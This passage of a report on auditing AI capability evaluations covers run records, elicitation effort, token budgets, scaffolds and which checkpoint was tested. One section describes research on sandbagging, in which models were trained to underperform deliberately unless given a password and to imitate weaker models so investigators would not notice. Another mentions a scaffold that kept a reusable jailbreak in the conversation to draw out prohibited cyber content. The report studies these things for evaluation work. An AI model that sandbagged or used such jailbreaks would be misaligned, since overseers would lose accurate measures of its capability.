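The simple test leaves out V, so it overestimates how much the score should vary. Batzner and colleagues derive the same effect by calculating how often two runs agree. The chance that they agree on a randomly chosen item is p² + (1 − p)² + 2V, so differences in difficulty make repeated runs agree more often.

How much this matters depends on where the original 60 successes fell. The table assumes that the rerun varies as much as the original.

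| Original successes | Standard error of one run | z for a rerun with 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution ignored | 1.5 points | 1.4 |
| 20 tasks solved once, 20 solved twice | 1.4 points | 1.5 |
| 10 tasks solved twice, 10 solved four times | 1.0 point | 2.1 |
| 12 tasks solved five times | About 0 | Very large |

With the third pattern, chance would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time, so a reviewer should start looking for a change in the setup. The zero in the last row shouldn't be taken as exact, since five successes in a row don't prove that the model would always succeed. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain 15 extra successes.

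The reviewer can learn more by checking which tasks the extra successes came from. Chance could reasonably explain 15 tasks gaining one success each, but not three tasks going from no successes in five attempts to five out of five. For any one task, the probability of such a jump is at most 1 in 1,024, reached when the model has an even chance of success on each attempt. Three such jumps among 100 tasks would almost certainly mean that something changed between the runs, such as a test server that failed to start in the first and worked in the second. In that case, the original 12% would be too low, even though the simple test found nothing wrong.

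### When the test software differs

In the best-known case of a changed setup, from 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7% on the multiple-choice test MMLU with Stanford's HELM software but 48.8% with EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. The weights and questions were the same. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to small differences in the prompts and a larger one in how the programs determined the model's answer. HELM had the model write a letter from A to D, while EleutherAI's program calculated the probability the model assigned to the full text of each answer and picked the highest.

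The choice of software even changed the ranking. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by 63.7% to 57.1% with HELM, but lost by 48.8% to 52.7% with EleutherAI's program. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the program to match the original MMLU code, so readers can't tell from its name alone which method produced a score. Hugging Face published the commits it had used, so readers can identify the method behind its scores.

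Batzner and colleagues found subtler differences when they repeated 14 public HELM benchmarks on three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They could match their items with those in HELM's official records for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

The other three combinations all involved the test with mismatched examples, Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Both runs had 1,000 questions, numbered in the same way, but they had no questions in common. A newer version of pandas, a common data library, had ordered the rows differently before the program drew its random sample, so the same random seed picked different products. Anyone who compared the runs by question number would have compared unrelated questions without noticing.

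Pythia officially scored zero on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a reasoning test, because its answers were empty. The model had begun each answer with a line break, and the software was set to stop at line breaks. In the rerun, the same model gave non-empty answers and scored above zero. The official run had apparently gone through a commercial provider, while the rerun used software on a local machine. Batzner and colleagues could see the empty answers in the shared data but had to search HELM's older files and source code for the likely cause.

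A third difference was harmless. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model, and some disagreement is normal because the benchmark uses a temperature of 1.

The remaining differences were smaller, and nobody has explained them. Most answers matched in spot checks, but some had changed, mainly Pythia's. The cause might be the checkpoint, the numerical precision, the tokenization, or something else in the serving software, and there isn't enough information in the surviving records to tell which. These were open models with public logs, so a reviewer of a closed model would usually have even less evidence.

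### The minimum run record

A run record is a machine-readable list of the model, code version, settings, purpose and files belonging to one evaluation run. The July 2026 guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets out what evaluators should keep at a minimum:

- the full logs of the tested model and of any judge model
- the model version and the provider
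- the commit of the evaluation code
- the settings of the test, including sampling settings, prompt templates and scoring rules
- labels that give the purpose of each run and its relationship to other runs, such as whether it was for debugging or was the final test

The guidance also tells evaluators to number the versions of each evaluation and to document whether the model's safeguards were on.

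This record would have explained the two LLaMA scores, because the commit and scoring rules differed. It would also have identified the provider as a possible cause of Pythia's empty answers. It might not have explained the Entity-Matching failure, where the benchmark's recipe and the random seed were the same and only a library had changed, because the list doesn't include library versions. It also omits the inference engine, numerical precision and hardware, although the guidance elsewhere recommends including any known details of how the provider serves the model. Container images are missing too, probably because the guidance leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents.

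For the invented cyber test, the record should therefore also include the versions of all installed packages, the exact container images, the engine and its version, the number format, and the type and number of GPUs. Software can record most of this automatically at the start of a run. An outside evaluator who reaches the model through a provider's service can't see the engine or the hardware, so the developer or provider has to supply those entries.

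## Scaffolding and the effort spent drawing out capability

With a complete run record, a reviewer could repeat the invented cyber test exactly. But if the developer made little effort to get good results from the model, the rerun would score about 12% again. The developer's evidence that the model can't do something is a set of failed attempts, so the reviewer also has to know how hard the developer tried to make it succeed.

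### From "it failed" to "it can't"

Written out in full, the developer's argument would go something like this:

1. The model succeeded in 12% of its attempts at the test tasks.
2. A model that does badly on these tasks would also do badly at real cyberattacks.
3. The developer tried at least as hard to make the model succeed as a real attacker would.
4. The model was not deliberately holding back.
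5. Attackers who use the model will therefore succeed less than 20% of the time.

A reviewer can check the score with the logs, the grader and a rerun. Records of the run can't show whether the tasks resemble real attacks, because that depends on the test's design. Separate evidence is also needed that the developer tried hard enough to draw out the model's capability and that the model performed as well as it could. If either assumption is false, the 12% is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so it can't show that the model's capability is below a threshold.

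A release decision usually depends on what a certain kind of attacker could do with certain resources. This is a narrower question than whether anybody could ever get the model to do something, which no amount of effort can rule out because somebody may find a better prompt the next day. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that attackers differ in their skill at drawing out capabilities, their knowledge of the field and their access to computing power. A developer can describe the attacker it has in mind and then try at least as hard as that attacker would.

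OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect harmful data, and a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars. It also assumes the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. Readers can dispute whether this attacker is too weak or too strong, which they could not do if the paper said only "we made extensive efforts".

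The reply has limits. Tokens get cheaper and methods improve, so an attack that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year. A developer that hosts its own model can test it again and tighten the safeguards, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer also chooses which attacker to describe, and could choose a weak one. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify the assumption that they drew out the model's full capability, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. A halt is a severe response to a gap in the evidence, but requiring developers to state the assumption would be useful even without the threat of a halt.

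### How much the budget matters

A tenfold larger budget produced gains of up to 59% on UK AISI's cyber ranges. That figure is hard to apply to other tests because a single number doesn't show how a score depends on the budget. It is also unclear what the same gain would do to the invented 12% score, which would rise to about 19% if the gain is relative or to 71% if it is in percentage points.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how inference compute affects results on seven benchmarks. They took the data for two cyber benchmarks from earlier UK AISI tests and ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the other five, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each attempt on those five had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. When the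 conversation grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model (context compaction).

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
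| SWE-Bench Pro, software projects | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems. The coding gains are small partly because testers already use large budgets for those benchmarks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two coding benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had stopped improving within the usual budget, which is small.

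A developer doesn't need a separate test for each budget. If the log records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, a single run with a high limit gives the whole curve below that limit:

score at budget t = attempts that succeeded within t tokens / all attempts

The end of the curve is the most informative part. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the score is still rising there:

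gain per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They treat any gain below one percentage point as a plateau. Suppose that the invented developer set a limit of 2 million tokens and that 54 of the 60 successes came within the first million. The score at half the limit would be 10.8%, so the gain per tenfold increase in tokens would be 1.2 / 0.30, or about 4 points. If the score kept rising at that rate, which is not guaranteed, it would reach the 20% threshold at about 200 million tokens. The reviewer could then ask whether the attacker the developer has in mind could afford that many.

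All ten models' scores on UK AISI's set of 71 cyber puzzles were still rising at 50 million tokens, so each score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack, two of the five models plateaued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently could get no further, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. A curve can also flatten because the test software limits the number of turns or the time, so the reviewer needs to know those limits too.

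Fixed token budgets can make models look less capable than they are, because they cut off the longest tasks first. According to UK AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. An expert would need roughly 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI also estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens, had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on 14-hour tasks.

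Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. A developer that tests every new model with the same budget will therefore increasingly underestimate its models' capabilities, even though a fixed budget looks like good scientific practice. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over a wide range of equal budgets. UK AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks.

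OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate may not deter an attacker who can cheaply try again. In a hypothetical case where each attempt costs $40 and has an independent 12% chance of success, an attacker would pay about $333 per success on average. If the model instead always solved the same 12% of tasks and never the others, each success on those tasks would cost $40, and retrying the others would never work.

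Results also depend on how many answers a model may submit and whether it gets feedback on them. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each one was correct, and 9.3 points without it. Feedback is realistic in a cyber test, since an attacker normally finds out whether an attack has worked. It is much less realistic for laboratory advice, which a novice can't check without doing the experiment. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, so a reviewer needs to know which rule the developer used.

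### The scaffold as evidence

A large budget is useful only if the scaffold lets the model use it well. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges with context compaction, and that a scaffold without compaction would underestimate models like this one. Kirgis and colleagues also collected evidence about tools, including cases in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and they report that adding a missing tool often improves performance by over 10%.

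No scaffold is best for every model. Batzner and colleagues compared results on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research. Replacing the benchmark's own scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lowered the cost for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but accuracy rose substantially for one and fell for the other. On CocoaBench, a set of general digital tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, though Codex was cheaper and faster. A developer can't assume that the scaffold that suited its last model will suit the next, so it should test each new model with several.

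Developers may not want to share a scaffold's code because it can be commercially valuable and is sometimes dangerous. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom scaffold that inserted a reusable jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there across turns. According to OpenAI, this drew out prohibited cyber content across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Publishing the code while the jailbreak still worked would have given attackers a working tool.

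A developer could instead run the same tasks with a public scaffold and report both scores. OpenAI already asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models with Codex, which is open source, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the run. If Codex scored 15% on the invented test, the developer's private scaffold would be worse than one that attackers can download, and its 12% would be poor evidence of a low capability. If Codex scored 7%, the private scaffold would have added five points, but a reviewer couldn't tell whether a better one would have added 15. Some models may also perform worse with open-source scaffolds because of how their providers trained them, according to evidence cited by Kirgis and colleagues.

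A public baseline is enough for comparing models if the developer uses it for all of them. It is too weak on its own to support a claim of low capability, so a reviewer of such a claim should either see the private code in confidence or be free to test the model with their own scaffold. If the developer shares full logs, withholding the code protects less than it seems to, because the logs include the prompts, the list of tools and any summaries the scaffold put back into the conversation.

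### What an elicitation record should hold

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a capability, and most of it takes place before the run that produces the headline score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. UK AISI has its researchers report methods that failed as well as those that worked. Suppose that the invented developer had tuned its setup on 40 separate tasks, with five attempts at each:

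| Setup | Token limit per attempt | Score on tuning tasks | Developer's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 2 million | 5% | Dropped, lost track of long tasks |
| Command line and compaction | 2 million | 9% | Kept as the base |
| Command line, compaction and a debugging tool | 2 million | 13% | Used for the final run |
| The same, with three copies of the model checking one another's plans | 6 million | 22% | Dropped, too slow and expensive |

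The last row could change a reviewer's opinion of the published claim because the developer had a setup that scored above 20% and chose not to use it in the final test. That choice may be reasonable if the attackers the developer worries about have little money, but the developer should have explained it. A reviewer couldn't learn any of this from the logs of the final run, which would show only an orderly test of one setup.

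The record should include the exact prompts, the code or a precise description of each scaffold, the computing cost, the budget curve and any data used for further training. It should also state how much time staff spent on elicitation. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and a team is unlikely to achieve gains that large in a few hours.

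How much a failed method proves also depends on how long the evaluators worked on it. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers didn't improve gpt-oss's results on a multiple-choice biology test. In cybersecurity, they found scaffolding and training on example solutions minimally effective, but they describe that investigation as brief. A reviewer should give little weight to a method's failure after two days of work, but can't tell how long the work took unless the evaluators report their hours.

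The record should also show which tasks the developer used for tuning. The Network recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of about two to five items, which evaluators use to try things out by hand and see how the model behaves
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, which they use to choose prompts, settings and other parts of the setup
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which they don't look at until the tuning is over and use only for the reported score

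Evaluators divide the tasks into separate sets because a setup can come to fit the tasks used to choose it. A prompt that happens to contain a hint for one task will raise the score on that task but not on similar ones. The Network calls failing to keep these sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Wallace and colleagues used a similar division in cybersecurity. They trained gpt-oss on high-school and college-level hacking puzzles and some with no difficulty label. They used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. Because the final puzzles were harder than the labelled training ones, the score also depended on how well the training carried over to harder puzzles.

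Mixing the sets is a less serious fault for a claim of low capability than it would be on an ordinary benchmark. It tends to raise the score, so a model that scores only 12% after the developer has tuned on the same tasks probably does no better on new ones. The fault matters more when the score is alarming, because the developer could dismiss a score of 25% as overfitting, and nobody could show otherwise without new tasks.

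The recommended proportions would suit a small test poorly. The developer might split the 100 invented tasks into 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. If the model always solved three of the 24 and never the others, it would score 12.5% with a standard error of about 7 points, too large to rule out a true rate above 20% on similar tasks. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. For an expensive agent test, the developer should probably tune on cheaper tasks of the same kind and keep most of the good ones for the end.

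### Outsiders who reviewed the effort

The gpt-oss study is also a good example of outside review, because the reviewers examined OpenAI's elicitation without repeating it. Wallace and colleagues had tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, then trained it to research biology questions with a web browser and to solve hacking puzzles. Overall, the resulting models scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged under its "High" danger threshold in both biology and hacking.

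OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to run such experiments themselves. This is a fair reason to have outsiders only review the method when a training run may cost millions of dollars, but it would be a poor reason in the case of prompts and scaffolds, which outside teams can test with ordinary access to a model.

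According to METR (2025), the reviewers initially received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and logs from tests of o4-mini, another model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. They could also question the researchers in a meeting, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes as a one-hour session. The reviewers therefore had an incomplete elicitation record.

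The review improved the study. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. METR recommended training gpt-oss on material more like that test, and OpenAI added a set of protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. gpt-oss still fell short of the experts, but the extra training makes that result more convincing. OpenAI also published more data on refusals, which helps readers distinguish refusal from inability. METR had asked for budget curves in both biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI provided them for one evaluation.

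OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to 8. METR had asked for clear criteria for the "High" threshold and considered that request only partly met, which may explain the difference. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR could therefore assess how hard OpenAI had tried to draw out the model's capabilities, but not how close the model had come to the "High" threshold.

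The terms of the review also limited it. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though it disclosed the edit and said its conclusions had not changed. The reviewers did no training themselves, so they had to trust that it had gone as described. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough money could try to draw out more capability, but by then OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model.

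METR's newer review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report raises a different problem. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so the company judged their capability mainly from a survey of 16 of its staff. An elicitation record is little help in checking such a claim. The raw evidence would be the survey questions, the 16 answers and some account of how each person had used the model. METR also saw nonpublic material from Anthropic, and its own earlier tests of Claude models gave it some evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's efforts.

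Reviews now also cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their own organisations. The subject is broader than elicitation, but a reviewer who sees several developers' methods can more easily notice when one has put in less effort than the others.

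### When the model holds back

A record of elicitation effort is informative only if the model's performance responds to that effort. A model that consistently sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in tests, could fail with every prompt, tool and budget, and its flat performance curve would look like a real limit on its ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team trained five models. Some underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password they scored at least 10 points higher, which showed that they still had the ability. The other models performed honestly but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse a second team, which had to work out which models were sandbagging.

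The investigators had 160 person-hours to read logs, try different prompts and use probes, tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. In a second phase they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They then classified two of the five correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

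The sandbagging models that were hardest to catch had learned to imitate a weaker model. They gave the kind of wrong answers that an honest but less capable model would give, so the logs contained nothing suspicious. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one model, but the odd habits also triggered them.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question returned every sandbagging model to its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity hardly matters for a capability claim, because the developer wants to know how well the model can do. The developer can train the model on a few demonstrations and report the higher score without explaining why the first one was lower.

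The demonstrations have to resemble the test. Training on examples from other tests, or training the model only to stop refusing, did not reliably remove the sandbagging. A reviewer should therefore check that the demonstrations came from the same kind of task as the final test, and that the developer took them from its tuning set.

Real sandbagging could be easier or harder to deal with than the sandbagging in the game. Those models were trained directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might train a model to fool evaluators. A model that plans its underperformance in its written reasoning would be easier to catch, but one with its own reasons for hiding an ability might resist training meant to draw it out. Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, including five from a practice game, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. All their tests had clear right answers, unlike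 many of the open-ended tasks evaluators give agents.

The correct demonstrations in the game came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under investigation. A developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger model to copy from, in which case people would have to write the demonstrations. An expert would need around 20 hours to produce one for an attack like The Last Ones. That costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a developer that claims its model can't carry out such an attack should be able to show that it paid for at least a few demonstrations.

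## Which model was tested, and access to it

Elicitation results are evidence only about the checkpoint they came from, and customers may be using a different one. A reviewer needs to know exactly which version the developer tested and whether anyone can still run it.

### One name, several models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for several configurations under one name. OpenAI tested harmful requests without the filters used in its products, but kept the protections for under-18s on when testing how the model treats teenagers. For the most dangerous biology skills, it also tested a helpful-only version. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards.

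The names of older models are also imprecise. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the Astra card may not be the same version as the one in Sol's own card. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that a score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's launch announcement changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day.

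Outside testers often get a version that customers never use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found in 2025 that UK AISI had tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. xAI said it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the final round of safety tests. Testing the released version is best for a reviewer, but xAI didn't name its outside testers, so nobody can ask them to confirm its claim.

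Two models can answer within a single run. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flagged a request in Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, and evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model did each task. An evaluator who skipped this step would have published a score that combined the two models' results.

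### Results with and without safeguards

A model described as "without safeguards" may lack refusal training, which changes the weights, or the filters, monitors and system prompts that operate around them, or both. Anthropic writes in one part of its September card that Mythos 5.1 relaxes certain safeguards for vetted users, and in another that it "has no safeguards". But the company used a separate helpful-only variant for its influence-campaign test, which suggests that the ordinary version still had some refusal training.

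Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report results both before and after they add safeguards. Results from before show how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and results from after show whether they work. In a small demonstration, GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Neither measurement alone would have shown that GPT-4o combined high capability with high compliance. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they had to use questions harmless enough not to trigger the filters.

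Without results from a helpful-only version, a reader has to guess how the model would have done on the questions it refused. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a warning threshold of 80%, or 48 questions. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 questions, so Astra must have refused or avoided 16. It would have reached the threshold by getting ten of those 16 right, which seems likely given that it got 38 of the other 44 right.

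OpenAI's adjustment counts refusals as correct answers. This is a sensible precaution because it can't understate what the model knows, but it makes the result hard to compare with others. On SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI reports 55.78% unadjusted and 63.11% adjusted, while SecureBio reports 57.8% with refusals left out. Leaving refusals out of OpenAI's figures gives about 60%. The remaining gap could come from a different checkpoint, a different setup or chance.

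A helpful-only version is a separate model, and it isn't always the stronger one. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 to 0.42. A developer that claims a model has low capability should therefore test both versions and report the higher score, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

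### What fixes a model's identity

The most exact identifier for a set of weights is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash. If the developer publishes the hash when the test is run and later presents another checkpoint as the one it tested, anyone with access to that checkpoint's file can detect the switch.

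A hash of the weights doesn't show how much two models differ. Storing the same weights with fewer bits changes the hash, and so does another month of training. The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the weights, so the safeguards need their own version numbers and dates. Anthropic published a corrected card for Claude Fable 5 two days after the original. According to its change log, the earlier text had described the "initial version" of one set of safeguards.

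For the invented cyber test, a full record of the model's identity might look like this:

| Entry | Tested version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the 3 March checkpoint, 16-bit | Hash of the 24 March checkpoint, 8-bit |
| Refusal training | None (helpful-only) | Yes |
| Filters and monitors | Off | Cyber filter, version 2 |
| System prompt | Test instructions only | Product prompt of 24 March |
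| Fallback to another model | Off | On for flagged requests |
| Dates | Tested 5–7 March | Released 28 March |
| Changes between the two | | Two weeks of further training on coding, refusal training, compression to 8 bits |

The last entry, two more weeks of training on code, is the main concern because it could make the model better at hacking. Refusal training and filters probably make the released model less useful to an attacker. Testing both versions on a small sample wouldn't be enough to check for an improvement in hacking. With 100 independent attempts per version, the difference between two scores near 12% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the test could miss an increase of 8 points, enough to reach the threshold. Repeating all 500 attempts on the release candidate would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

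Testing early checkpoints is still worthwhile because the developer then has time to fix what the testers find. But if the developer keeps training the model afterwards, it should publish a list of the changes and repeat the tests its safety claims depend on.

### The two o3 scores

The best-known dispute over differences between a tested model and the released one concerned mathematics, not safety. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and existing models had solved only about 2% of them. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

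The two organisations disagreed less than the headlines suggested. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Chance can't explain the gap between 10% and 25%, which would be about 3.5 standard errors even if each test had used only 150 problems.

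Three other explanations remain:

- **The model.** According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview that ARC Prize had tested in December on its own reasoning puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version did significantly worse on them.
- **The compute.** ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the preview's scores as 75.7% with an ordinary budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Dataconomy adds that the released model had smaller compute tiers.
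- **The problems.** Epoch used an updated release of FrontierMath with a different number of problems.

If OpenAI had published its score on each problem, anyone could easily have checked the last explanation by comparing the two results on the problems they shared. To tell the other two explanations apart, a reviewer would need four results on those problems, with the preview and the released model each run on a low and a high budget. OpenAI's two December scores may already have covered the preview, and Epoch's test covered the released model on an ordinary budget. The missing result was for the released model on December's high budget, which only OpenAI could have produced because the public had no access to that setting.

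Epoch didn't know what the high scores meant. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, suggested extreme compute, tools, scaffolding or a majority vote among several answers. He had the reasoning traces from a similar high-scoring run of the smaller o3-mini. They were extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes. The traces are good evidence that extra compute helped, but they can't show whether the public model would have done as well with the same amount.

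OpenAI's access to the problems raised another doubt. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of them and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. A separate score on the holdout set would have been useful, though a score of 25% on only 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

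Both scores also came from a faulty set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Epoch now publishes its prompt, its limit of one million tokens per problem and the logs for the public problems, so anyone in a similar dispute today would have much better evidence to start from.

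In September 2026, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quoted two ARC Prize scores for Astra on a newer set of puzzles, 63% and 99%. The 99% score came from a test that used a "provider adapter harness", where "harness" apparently means software that runs around the model.

### What each level of access allows

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of access that people often lump together, one of which is access to the model itself. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. White-box access adds full use of the activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and the gradients that developers use to train it.

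The second is information about the model, from its training data to the developer's own test results, and the third is time. From these, Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they think correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Their levels don't refer to regrading, rerunning and re-elicitation, but it is fairly clear which of these each one would allow:

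| Level | Access to the model | Information on tests and settings | Working days | Rechecking it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, and filters on or off | System prompt, tools, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 | Re-elicitation with new prompts and scaffolds, only a rough rerun |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control of sampling | Adds sampling settings and a detailed account of test methods | At least 20 | A closer rerun, re-elicitation through training |
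| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and training with a custom objective | Adds full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | All three, if the reviewer also gets the tasks and the grader |

Regrading is possible only at the highest access level, AL3, because the lower levels don't include the transcripts. This order suits outsiders who want to run new tests, which is the use Charnock and colleagues mainly have in mind. For rechecking a published result, transcripts should come before deeper access to the model. The 500 logs of the invented cyber test reveal far less about the model than its gradients do. The transcripts may contain hazardous details or private scaffolding, but the developer can redact them or show them only to selected reviewers. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to choose different levels for different kinds of access, so a developer could offer AL1 access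 to the model together with AL3 transcripts.

More of one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, which may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even with all the training data. Evaluators also need time to use their access. With three weeks or less, they usually can't build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

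Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within reach today, but they know of no outside evaluators who have tried white-box access on a closed model. Developers have reason to refuse, because deep access could help someone steal the weights. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

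### Checking which model an API serves

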